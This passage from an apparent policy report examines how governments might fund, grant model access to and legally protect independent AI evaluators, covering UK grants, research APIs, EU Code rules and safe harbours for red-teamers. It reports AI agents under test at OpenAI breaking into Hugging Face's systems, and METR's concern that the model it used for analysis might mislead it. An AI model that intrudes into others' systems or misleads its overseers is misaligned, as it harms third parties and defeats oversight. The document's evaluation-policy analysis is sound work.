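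Another agency, Innovate UK, funds benchmarks through its *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* scheme, which offered at least £4.5 million in 2026 for projects in health and advanced materials. Each project must publish an open benchmark with software that others can run. A small company can recover up to 70% of its costs, so it shares the financial risk with the government. The benchmarks will mostly measure how useful a model is for tasks such as drug discovery, and the scheme's stated purpose is to help the AI industry grow.

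Much of AISI's other grant money supports neighbouring fields. Its Systemic Safety Grants were worth £8.5 million, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The first 20 awards, announced in AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, went to research on protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) describes a bigger programme, partly funded by AI companies, for research into making AI systems behave as intended. Neither programme is mainly about creating evaluators.

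The UK government's 2025 roadmap, which covers assurance of all kinds of AI systems, is the most direct attempt to build a market. The government found that the quality of assurance services was unclear, suitable staff were scarce, clients withheld information and the market gave little incentive to invest in new methods. Its remedy for the weak incentives was an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to identify and address the risks of highly capable AI. The government planned to open the first round in spring 2026. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), a database entry last updated in July, lists the fund as active but names no recipients.

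An earlier and smaller scheme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, did produce results. It awarded a little over £500,000 to four teams that developed ways to audit AI systems for bias in health care, recruitment, finance and higher education. It ended in March 2025, and the teams' methods are public. This shows that a small grant can pay for a usable method, but not that anyone will buy audits that use it.

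By 2026 the government was also trying to act as an early customer. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) announced research contracts of £250,000 to £10 million, under which companies keep their intellectual property and may get some money up front. One of the first four competitions comes close to buying evaluations. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) calls it "Agent security and resilience testing". Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* explains that the competition seeks an evidence-based way for an organisation's head of security to judge the risks of using a particular AI agent in a particular setting.

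The scheme has since grown from £100 million to £180 million. Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the scheme's first two contracts on 2 December, neither of which was for testing agents. One is worth £3.1 million for connecting AI to defence systems, and the other is worth £2 million for cheaper computing.

Britain still puts far more money into its own testing body than into outside evaluators. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million in October, about 11 times the size of the Innovation Fund. Some of this may reach outsiders through contracts. In 2023, for example, the government bought £406,100 of AI safety research from the security company Trail of Bits, according to Find a Tender, the official register of public contracts. It held no open call for bids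 for that work, or for a 2025 contract, also listed on Find a Tender, for research and evaluations for AISI. Buying directly is quick, but it favours suppliers that officials already know.

### Proposals to go further

Six months before the Oxford memo, *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) proposed a more ambitious programme to make Britain a leader in "AI assurance technologies", a broad category that includes auditing tools, security products and watermarks. It argued that companies hesitate to invest because they don't know what regulators will require, which tools customers will want, or whether demand will arrive in time.

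The proposed programme would give £10 million from AISI's existing budget to early-stage projects, along with free use of public computing power. A further £50 million would go to pull mechanisms, which pay only for success: prizes, milestone payments and advance market commitments. Private donors would add to the public money. One suggestion is a £10 million prize for techniques that let an auditor confirm a claim about a model without seeing the data, such as the claim that its training data contained nothing sensitive.

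Britain has since adopted measures that resemble parts of this plan. The Innovation Fund is about the size of the proposed seed grants. Sovereign AI has offered start-ups up to a million hours each on public processors and lists "trust & assurance" among the fields it favours. Public processors are useful for testing models that anyone can download, but most leading models run only on computers their developers control.

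The roadmap contains no advance purchase commitment, and one would be harder to write for evaluations than for the vaccines that Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways cite as a precedent. A government can specify which strains a vaccine must protect against and measure whether it does. It is much harder to specify a good test for an ability that no model has yet shown, and an evaluator might meet the letter of the specification with a test that measures little. Models may also advance enough to make the specification obsolete before anyone delivers the test. Commitments would probably work best for products that a buyer can check, such as software that detects faulty tests, or for repeated runs of an evaluation that experts already trust.

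In the United States, NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) recommended federal support for test datasets, computing power, independent red-teaming and research into better evaluation methods. It also recommended that Congress fund the US AI Safety Institute and establish the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data. These recommendations to agencies and Congress did not provide any funding.

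Philanthropy now pays for some of this work. Founders Pledge, a charitable funder, made five grants in the first half of 2026 to help official testing bodies test for the right risks and to make the system more durable. It argued that the American and British institutes and the EU's AI Office all needed outside expertise "simply to fulfil their basic mandates". If so, governments need outside evaluators even if developers never hire them.

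### Whether subsidies build a market

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways expect public money to attract private money, citing NASA's Lunar Lander Challenge, in which $2 million in prizes led to $20 million of investment. That ratio is good for the government, but it is worrying for entrants if they and their backers put in ten times what they could win. An evaluator with 20 staff could not afford many such contests.

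They also cite a forecast by Juniper Ventures that the world market for these technologies will grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, more than doubling every year. Official British forecasts vary widely too. A government report from late 2024, which Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth* summarises, forecast that the country's assurance market would reach £6.5 billion by 2035. The roadmap ten months later forecast £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption fell. It counted 524 companies in the market, but only a small share were third-party providers. This broad market could grow while the few organisations that test for dangerous abilities stay small.

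Free tools may reduce demand for outside evaluators, because developers can use them to improve their own testing. Wodecki (2024) presented Inspect at its launch as a way for businesses to test their own models before release. Lower demand would hurt the evaluation market, though not necessarily safety. Free tools probably still help outsiders more than developers, because a large developer can afford to build its own and a new evaluator often cannot. They also let an outsider rerun a developer's test and check the result, which is difficult if the developer used private software.

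A common tool could also lead everyone to test the same things. The library of ready-made evaluations poses more of this risk than Inspect itself, which puts few limits on what a test can measure, because running an existing test costs much less than developing a new one. Developers can also train their models on public tests, which makes high scores less meaningful. A government could respond by paying specifically for new tests, keeping some of them private and funding two groups to examine the same risk in different ways. A fault in the shared software could still distort many evaluations at once, although open code gives outsiders a chance to find it.

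Grants raise a different problem if they reward findings that attract attention. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators already have two reasons to look for dramatic capabilities. News outlets and social media spread such findings, and developers can benefit from them because a model that could help a hacker sounds like a powerful product. How often a model misbehaves in normal use matters more, but a 1% rate makes almost as good a headline as a 50% rate, so evaluators gain little from measuring it carefully.

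Leicht presents this as a problem with the whole field and offers no data on which projects get grants. The argument applies to public funders if they judge past work by the attention it got. They can reduce the risk by choosing projects for their question and method and paying in full whatever the result. The biology trial is a modest counterexample, since its researchers published their main result even though it was undramatic.

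Leicht also worries about funding, because the same funders often support both evaluators and the policy groups that campaign for more evaluation, which gives opponents an easy criticism. Leicht would prefer for-profit evaluators who are less attached to the cause and work for government institutes and other clients with no stake in the industry. Government purchases would fit this well. One drawback is that attachment to the cause may also help keep some evaluators honest.

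The most serious objection is that grantees may never find paying customers. Innovate UK asks applicants to estimate the size of their market, but those estimates don't show that anyone will buy. There are some signs of demand. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, investors want evidence of assurance before they invest, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and buyers of AI are starting to put it in contracts. techUK is a trade association with a role in carrying out the roadmap, so it has reason to be optimistic. These customers also mostly want to know whether a product will work and whether it creates legal risk, and few of them will pay to test whether a model could help someone make a virus.

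Leicht similarly distinguishes commercial assurance, which ordinary demand can sustain, from safety evaluations, which depend on grants, state contracts or rules that require them. If so, temporary subsidies make sense for commercial assurance, which may need help only until it has enough customers. For safety evaluations, the government would have to remain a customer or require developers to buy them. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways accept much of this and pair their subsidies with a three-year plan for mandatory standards. A grant programme that ends after two to four years, with no continuing government purchases or mandate in place, could leave behind good software but few evaluators.

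### How to tell if a subsidy worked

The number of projects funded is a poor measure of what the grants achieved, because some projects would have happened anyway. The Challenge Fund asks for research that would not go ahead without its money, but applicants have an incentive to claim this even if it is untrue. A better method is to compare the winners with applicants who only just missed out. This should be possible for Innovate UK's benchmark competition. The agency warned applicants that they might have a 10% chance of success, and its £4.5 million is enough for roughly ten projects, so there could be about 90 unsuccessful applicants. If those who came closest built similar benchmarks with other money, the grants achieved little.

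The most useful measure of a programme that aims to create evaluators is how much recipients earn two or three years later from customers who were free to choose another evaluator. A government should also find out whether other groups have reproduced the results of the funded tests, and whether any result changed a decision about releasing a model. Downloads are a poor measure of Inspect's success because they include those by developers' own teams. A government would learn more by asking new evaluators how long their first test took to build and what they would have done without the software. AISI's bounty took its last submissions in March 2025, the month the Fairness Innovation Challenge ended, so enough time has passed to follow up on both in this way.

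## Research APIs and other access to models

An evaluator needs the developer's permission as well as money. A crash-test laboratory can buy a car from any dealer, but nobody sells an unreleased AI model or a public one with its safeguards removed. According to *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 forum post, the leading companies' most powerful models were not available to the public at any price that June.

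A lack of access makes the entry condition harder to meet because it limits the number of engagements an evaluator can take on. Suppose developers buy 24 evaluations a year, and half of them require access that developers give only to evaluators they already know. A newcomer that needs 12 engagements to break even would have to win all 12 of the others. A grant would reduce the number it needs, but would not let it compete for the evaluations that require access.

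### Levels of access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses three broad terms for access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of what happens inside the model. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Evaluators usually need a more specific kind of access than these terms describe.

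Evaluators can run most benchmarks and many agentic tests by sending automated queries through the interface that customers use. They can also red-team the product as the public sees it. The main limitation is that evaluators learn little from a refusal about what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards.

A language model writes in small pieces of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. These output probabilities show how likely the model was to give other answers. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise begins to comply. An evaluator who can only read answers would have to ask about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. With the probabilities, the evaluator could estimate from one query how likely the model is to begin with a particular compliant phrase. Some developers also hide the model's written reasoning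 from customers, and an evaluator who can read it may learn why the model acted as it did.

Model versions with fewer safeguards let evaluators measure a dangerous ability directly. Developers often have a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Evaluators can also compare this version with the public one to see how much the safeguards achieve. A METR employee commented on the forum post that always working under the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable would be "pretty bad" for measuring how well models do AI research.

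Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen examples. It can bring out abilities that prompting misses and show how easily someone could train the safeguards away. This matters most for models the developer plans to release openly, because anyone will be able to fine-tune them. Thurnherr and colleagues add that thieves might leak the weights of a closed model, so evaluators should sometimes test closed models as if they were open.

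Internal activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. An evaluator can train a small program, called a probe, to look for patterns in them, such as differences between honest and deceptive answers. An evaluator who can also change the activations can switch off part of the model and see how its behaviour changes. This might eventually reveal deception that isn't apparent from the model's answers.

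Access to documents and staff helps evaluators interpret results, and audits depend on it. For example, only the developer can check whether the test questions were in the training data. The levels of access therefore don't follow a strict order. An auditor checking a company's security may need its records and engineers but not the model's activations, while a benchmark may need only ordinary queries.

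### The proposal for research APIs

The idea of giving researchers more access than customers predates most of today's evaluators. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggested that researchers get special logins and that governments might require developers of widely used models to let outsiders study them. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) set out what such a login should include.

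One study analysed 66 papers on AI safety published since 2020 and included interviews with 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers from private companies, 26 studied only models to which the researchers had internal access, compared with one of the 18 from universities. Seven of the interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said that access often determined which projects they pursued.

Eight complained that developers disclosed too little about their models. For example, a researcher published an explanation of a model's odd behaviour that depended on the model having been trained with human feedback, but later learned from several sources that it had not been.

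Bucknall and Trager recommend a research API with five features beyond what customers get:

- information about which model the researcher is using, how large it is and how the developer trained it
- output probabilities, and control over how the model chooses among possible answers
- old versions that stay available, so that others can repeat an experiment
- fine-tuning, with details of how it works
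- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

Developers would give access to the more sensitive features only to researchers they trusted, and only as much access as a project needed. A board independent of the company's research could decide who qualified.

The proposal leaves out activations and weights, partly because methods for using them were immature in 2023. Many evaluations at the time needed only ordinary queries, preferably with fine-tuning. The interviewees expected this to change as models became more capable, and European rules written two years later do include activations. There were only twelve interviews, and the search for papers began with those published by five AI companies and research groups, so it probably exaggerates how much of the field had internal access.

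### Running a test without seeing the secrets

Developers want to protect their weights and training data. Evaluators want to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees the questions could train its next model on them. Privacy-preserving methods are meant to let the two sides work together without having to trust each other completely.

Bucknall and Trager describe an approach from OpenMined, an organisation that develops such tools. In outline, it could work like this:

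1. The developer publishes a mock version of the system, with the same structure as the real one but fake contents. The owner of any private test data does the same.
2. The evaluator writes its test using the mock versions and checks that the code runs.
3. The developer and the owner of the data inspect the code and approve it.
4. The code runs remotely on the real model and data.
5. The evaluator receives only the results that everyone agreed to release.

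The real model still has to be run on the real data, and if the developer does this on an ordinary computer, the developer could read the test questions. One solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. Both sides then have to trust the hardware and the approved code, but they no longer have to trust each other with the data.

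This method works best when the answer is short. An evaluator who learns only that the model passed 612 of 1,000 tasks learns almost nothing about how the developer built it. But evaluators often need the transcripts too, and these reveal much more. The trial and error of manual elicitation is also hard to do this way. The method is therefore better suited to running finished tests, and to answering questions such as whether a training set contains certain documents, than to developing new tests, the work that Thurnherr and colleagues most want to support.

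### What developers have offered since

Some of the features that Bucknall and Trager wanted soon became available. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined six developers and found that many allowed fine-tuning through their ordinary interfaces. Some offered researchers subsidised use. Researchers still often lacked access to base models (models before the training that turns them into assistants) and model families, and separate access to the filters around a model. Poor information about versions made experiments hard to repeat. Developers could also suspend researchers' accounts if their tests looked like misuse, and few had a good appeals process.

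Since then, developers have opened more access through separate programmes and private agreements. Outside organisations can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program if safeguards block their security work, according to comments on *Model access for third-parties*. One commenter knew of no similar programme for safeguards on AI research. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions so that METR could evaluate the model before release. Apollo had no access to a version of Claude Fable without its strict filters on AI research, according to another comment.

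Some agreements give evaluators deeper access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, read the models' reasoning and reviewed unpublished evidence. Each company could decide which of its unpublished evidence the report included. The independent evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 should get even deeper access.

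A well-known evaluator can thus get far more access in 2026 than in 2023, but mainly by negotiating with each developer. Hurel and colleagues, who consulted 39 experts, concluded that the security risks of access were still "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised". A new evaluator can't look up what access a given test requires, what security measures it needs or whom to ask.

### Four roles for government

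Governments can fund the technology for access to models, negotiate access on evaluators' behalf, require developers to grant it, or host it themselves. Thurnherr and colleagues propose the first three.

| Role | What the government does | Who decides which evaluators get in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Pays for research APIs and privacy-preserving tools | The developer | Developers may not use them |
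| Negotiating | Asks developers to admit evaluators and helps settle the terms | The developer, under some pressure | The government may have little to bargain with |
| Requiring | Makes access a legal duty | The developer or a regulator, depending on the rule | Somebody has to define and enforce "adequate" access |
| Hosting | Runs a secure facility where evaluators test models | The government | The facility needs the developers' models and becomes a target for theft |

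Whether funding the technology helps depends on why developers refuse access. Hurel and colleagues emphasise security, and if they are right, better tools should persuade developers to share more. However, Google supported their work, and developers stand to benefit from this explanation. Harrington and Vermeulen, supported by the Mozilla Foundation, point out that developers can favour research that fits their own priorities or threatens their business less. Better tools would do little about that. Both explanations are probably true for different kinds of access, since sharing activations raises a technical problem but telling researchers which version of a model they are using does not.

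Negotiation could also make evaluators more independent. Thurnherr and colleagues note that a public body acting as broker would see the contracts between developers and evaluators and could check whether the evaluators were examining the right risks. But the UK's AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce, so its own access depends largely on developers' goodwill. It may hesitate to risk that goodwill for an evaluator whose report could embarrass a developer.

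Harrington and Vermeulen propose an access programme run by an independent mediator instead of the developers. A government could take on this role by hosting access, much as statistics offices let approved researchers analyse confidential records in secure rooms. Small evaluators could then share the cost of security. However, the government would control who gets access. A change of leadership could end the programme or steer it towards politically convenient questions, and developers would worry about having several companies' models in one place. Governments can also restrict access, and one commenter on the forum post thought that outsiders might now need government approval to use an unreleased American model.

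### The European rules

The EU has gone furthest towards requiring access. Its AI Act places duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to fulfil them or show that they comply by other means. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the European Commission could begin enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, including by requesting access to models. That power gives access to the regulator, while the Code deals with outside evaluators.

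The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the Code, covers access before and after release. Before release, developers who sign the Code must evaluate the model themselves and have qualified outsiders evaluate it too. They must give evaluators adequate access, which can include activations, output probabilities, the model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get enough computing power, engineering support and time. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations.

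A developer may skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe. It may also skip it if it searches early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of evaluators can therefore weaken the rule, which strengthens the case for subsidising evaluators.

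After release, developers must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version, its reasoning and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators, and may not train on the tests without permission. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service or misusing personal data. Developers can normally delay publication of the findings for no more than 30 business days after learning of them.

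These terms are much better than the ordinary customer access that Brundage and colleagues found most evaluators had. However, they require a developer to give access to a qualified organisation without guaranteeing it to any particular one, so a developer that disliked an evaluator's report could choose another for its next model. The ban on retaliation might cover this in some cases, but an evaluator would struggle to prove why it was not chosen.

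The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. That is still few possible clients, though it could be more than the number of companies that now regularly buy outside evaluations.

Illinois's audit law and California's SB 813, a bill to certify independent verifiers, will both depend on how much access developers give the outsiders who check them. California's legislature passed SB 813 in August, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

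### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

An inquiry in the summer of 2026 shows how much deep access can cost and how much it can depend on the developer. After AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms.

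Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. That was too much to read in six days, so the researchers used AI agents to search and summarise it. This used roughly $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free.

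That is about ten times what the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent on all its test runs, and more than the largest grant from the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund. The hypothetical evaluator from the second section makes $200,000 on each engagement before its fixed costs. If it had to buy these credits itself without raising its price, it would lose $200,000 instead. An organisation that could not afford to analyse the records would have had little use for them, so a right to see documents may have to come with computing power. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast METR could use its model from 40 million to 400 million word fragments a minute, and METR might not have been able to get that increase just by paying for it.

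The inquiry depended on OpenAI in other ways too:

- **Scope.** OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry would cover. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and excluded the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.
- **Tools.** METR analysed the records with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. It could not rule out that the model had misled it.
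- **Access to the main model.** METR could not question the model behind the other 95%. OpenAI said that it had deactivated this model and that its own researchers could not use it either.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. METR could state whether important information was missing, and reported that nothing important had gone except where the text mentioned it.

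METR wrote that it wanted to keep good relationships with developers and avoid discouraging them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected its drafting and redactions, although it stood by its substantive conclusions. In terms of the accuracy condition, METR risked losing future access, though not fees.

The arrangement also gave METR some influence, because a developer has a reason to share more when the evaluator can tell readers what it did not see. OpenAI at first planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 records. When METR noted in its draft reports that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and provided many more.

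Some readers thought the terms were still too restrictive. One commenter on the forum copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The commenter suggested requiring this by law after serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months. At the brief investigation's rate of spending, 20 working days would use about $1.3 million of credits.

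### Objections to wider access

NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* names security among the main risks of access, alongside legal claims against researchers. Bucknall and Trager point out that someone with extensive access to a model's activations can approximate its weights, so an interface that doesn't provide the weights may still leak them. Hurel and colleagues list other dangers, including stolen passwords, accidental exposure and access that continues after an evaluation ends.

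Developers can reduce these risks by giving each evaluator only the access its test needs, ending that access on a fixed date and keeping the most sensitive work on their own premises. Developers already have to protect their models from dishonest or careless employees, and many of the same defences work against outsiders. One commenter on the forum post argued that the overall risk need not rise much if only one outsider had access for every five employees who did. This seems right for a few well-vetted evaluators, but it is less convincing for a large and growing market, in which the least secure evaluator could expose a model.

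Someone could also misuse a model without stealing anything, by using a version without safeguards to plan an attack. Privacy-preserving tools help little if the evaluator has to read the dangerous answers. Vetting evaluators, recording what they do and limiting their numbers would help more. The European Code allows developers to give fewer evaluators access to the less guarded versions, under stricter security.

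Developers also fear losing trade secrets. A competitor can train a cheaper model to imitate a model's ordinary answers, but every paying customer already has that opportunity. Evaluators create a new risk mainly when they see internals, training methods or unreleased models. Confidentiality agreements protect such secrets but may prevent evaluators from publishing the evidence for their conclusions. For example, OpenAI let METR quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property. Showing the full evidence to a government body would at least let someone else check the conclusions.

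The risk that a developer withdraws access is harder to remove by contract, because an evaluator will also want to test the developer's next model. Free credits make the problem worse if an evaluator comes to rely on them. A government could supply credits or require developers to pay into a common pool, but the developer would still control the model. A legal duty to provide access would help most if it let a regulator or evaluators challenge a refusal.

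Wider access could also favour established evaluators. Developers reasonably prefer organisations with secure offices and a good record, and the European Code calls for both security and experience. If security requirements added $400,000 a year to the hypothetical evaluator's fixed costs, the evaluator would need 14 engagements to break even instead of 12. Newcomers also find it hard to build a record without access. They can start with open models, which 10 of the 18 university papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample used. A published evaluation method or equivalent research also counts as evidence of expertise under the Code. With published criteria for each level of access, newcomers would know what to work towards, and a shared secure facility would save each of them the cost of building its own.

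## Government taking on evaluators' legal liability

A lawsuit can ruin even an evaluator with enough money and access. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model is safe to release, and a criminal then uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital might sue the evaluator as well as the developer. If the evaluator had instead published a damaging report, the developer might have sued it for revealing confidential information.

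Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments could bear some of evaluators' legal risk for a few years. Whether they should depends largely on whose claims they would cover, because evaluators can be sued either for being too lenient or for being frank.

### Who might sue an evaluator

The developer may sue over the evaluator's testing methods or publications. An invited evaluator has usually signed a confidentiality agreement, and one who tests a public model without an invitation may break the terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, also point to two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation, and companies have used it against security researchers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows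 lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. Applying these laws to someone who tricks a chatbot into ignoring its rules is complicated. OpenAI has argued in court that the New York Times's research into its model amounted to hacking.

People who relied on an evaluator's report may sue if it was wrong. One might be an investor who bought shares in a developer because the report praised its safeguards. American and English courts have long worried that one careless report could expose an auditor to unlimited claims, so they usually let only certain readers sue, such as those the auditor knew would use the report. These limits are not entirely predictable. In 1969 a California appeals court allowed a shopper who had slipped in new shoes to pursue a claim against the publisher of Good Housekeeping because the shoes carried the magazine's seal.

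Finally, people harmed by a model may sue the evaluator that passed it, even if they never saw the report. They would have to show that the evaluator owed them a duty, that it was careless, and that a competent test would have prevented the harm. The last is especially hard to show, because the developer might have released the model anyway, or an attacker might have used a different model. Such a claim would probably fail, but the damages could be enormous if it succeeded, and even a successful defence is expensive.

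These claims affect the accuracy condition in opposite ways. Developers are most likely to sue over adverse reports, which makes honesty more expensive, while investors and victims have reason to sue over reports that were too reassuring, which makes leniency more expensive. In the earlier example, honesty cost the evaluator $500,000 on average and leniency cost $200,000. If an honest adverse report also carried a 10% chance of a $1 million claim from the developer, honesty would cost $600,000. Protecting evaluators from developers' claims would make it easier for them to enter the market and report accurately. Protecting them from claims by investors and victims would also help them enter, but would weaken their reason to be careful.

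The division isn't perfect, since a developer can also sue an evaluator for leaking its secrets or doing poor work, and those claims should probably remain. But it helps explain why NTIA said in 2024 that independent evaluation may depend on exposing some people, "perhaps" auditors, to liability and protecting others, "perhaps" researchers. An auditor sells assurance to people who rely on it. A researcher who looks for flaws in a public model usually promises nothing to anyone, and mainly needs protection from the company whose flaws the research reveals.

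### Five ways to reduce the risk

| Response | What it does | Who bears the loss from an evaluator's mistake | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Explains what the existing law requires | The same people as before | Courts may disagree with it |
| Safe harbour | Rules out lawsuits or penalties for people who meet set conditions | The injured party | A voluntary promise binds only the company that makes it |
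| Cap on damages | Limits what an evaluator can owe | The evaluator up to the cap, and the injured party above it | Victims of the largest accidents lose most |
| Insurance | Replaces an uncertain loss with a yearly premium | The insurer, up to the policy limit | Insurers may refuse cover or exclude the worst risks |
| Government indemnity | Pays the evaluator's legal losses from public money | Taxpayers, up to any limit | Evaluators have less reason to be careful |

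Guidance costs the government the least of these measures. A government could explain which kinds of red-teaming it regards as lawful, what an evaluator should put in a report to limit reliance on it, and which contract terms to refuse. This would help evaluators who overestimate their legal risk, but not those who estimate it correctly.

Insurance doesn't reduce the average cost of claims, and the insurer adds its own expenses and profit to the premium. The hypothetical evaluator from the second section expects $400,000 a year in legal costs. If it paid a $500,000 premium to insure against them, it would need 13 engagements a year to break even instead of 12. In exchange, a $20 million claim would no longer bankrupt it.

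Insurers need to estimate how often claims will occur, which is difficult in a new field. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes how unpredictable liability caused a panic in the American insurance market in the 1980s. Vaccine makers, day-care providers and municipalities struggled to afford cover, and some couldn't get it. A government could help by paying only for losses above what private insurers will cover. Evaluators would still pay premiums, and insurers would have a reason to check the evaluators' methods.

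### Safe harbours for researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that developers voluntarily make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue anyone who researched its models in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would waive any terms of use that banned the research and treat the research as authorised under computer-access law. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, have applications for access reviewed independently, and offer a fair appeals process.

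To keep the protection, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep them confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), avoid disrupting the service and leave other people's data alone. Courts could check afterwards whether a researcher had followed these rules, so developers would not have to judge researchers' motives in advance.

The developer would not pay researchers' legal losses, although the proposal's summary uses the word "indemnifying". If a third party sued a researcher, the developer would only make it known that the research had been done in good faith. The developer's promises also could not protect researchers from prosecution. Testing whether an image generator will produce illegal pictures, for example, may itself be a crime, so Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments create their own safe harbours for such work.

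To show why the promises were needed, the team reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Several had safe harbours for traditional security research, such as finding a way into other people's accounts, but these generally did not cover attempts to get a model to produce hate speech or dangerous instructions. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith, so a researcher could follow every rule and still lose protection. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have a process for appealing against enforcement.

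Most of the harm that Longpre and colleagues documented was account suspensions. They knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist without warning or refunds while the artist was investigating whether its image generator copied protected works. Longpre and colleagues also drew on informal discussions among people who do this work, and acknowledged that these left out anyone the legal risk had already deterred. Their evidence shows that the risk affected researchers, but not how many evaluators it deterred.

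Developers have since changed some of their policies. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief by some of the same researchers, still concluded that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), an inventory of company programmes, found that Anthropic gave outside safety researchers free credits but kept them under its standard usage policies.

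In January 2026, the security company HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. Adopters promise not to sue good-faith researchers, exempt them from some terms of service and support them if somebody else sues over the authorised work. The announcement named no AI developer that had adopted it. The policy covers only the adopter's own systems, and HackerOne writes in its documentation that third parties "are not bound". An evaluator testing an application built on another company's model might therefore need permission from both companies.

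CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of outside research. OpenAI chose the members of its red-teaming network and decided what they worked on. Anthropic's policy for reporting security flaws allowed only the testing needed to prove a flaw existed, and required researchers to wait for notice from the company before disclosing it. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer said it did not necessarily cover all AI research.

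A government could make these protections more dependable by putting them in law, as *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) urged the US Congress to do. Europe's Code of Practice offers part of this protection by banning retaliation, but it binds only developers who sign it. A statutory safe harbour would cost taxpayers very little. It need not excuse lenient reports, because it could cover only legal claims by the developer over good-faith testing and publication. Its main risk is that people planning misuse might pose as researchers. The reporting rules help reduce this risk, and protection from lawsuits would not give anyone access to a model with fewer safeguards.

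### What an indemnity would have to specify

In the Oxford memo, Thurnherr and colleagues worry that newcomers who don't know what liability they may face could feel pressure to sign "exploitative contracts". They first propose clear public guidance. They add that AISIs could take on liability for third parties in the short term, which would make entering the sector less risky. They don't specify which claims this would cover or exclude, how much a government might pay, or what would happen to claims that arrive after the arrangement ends.

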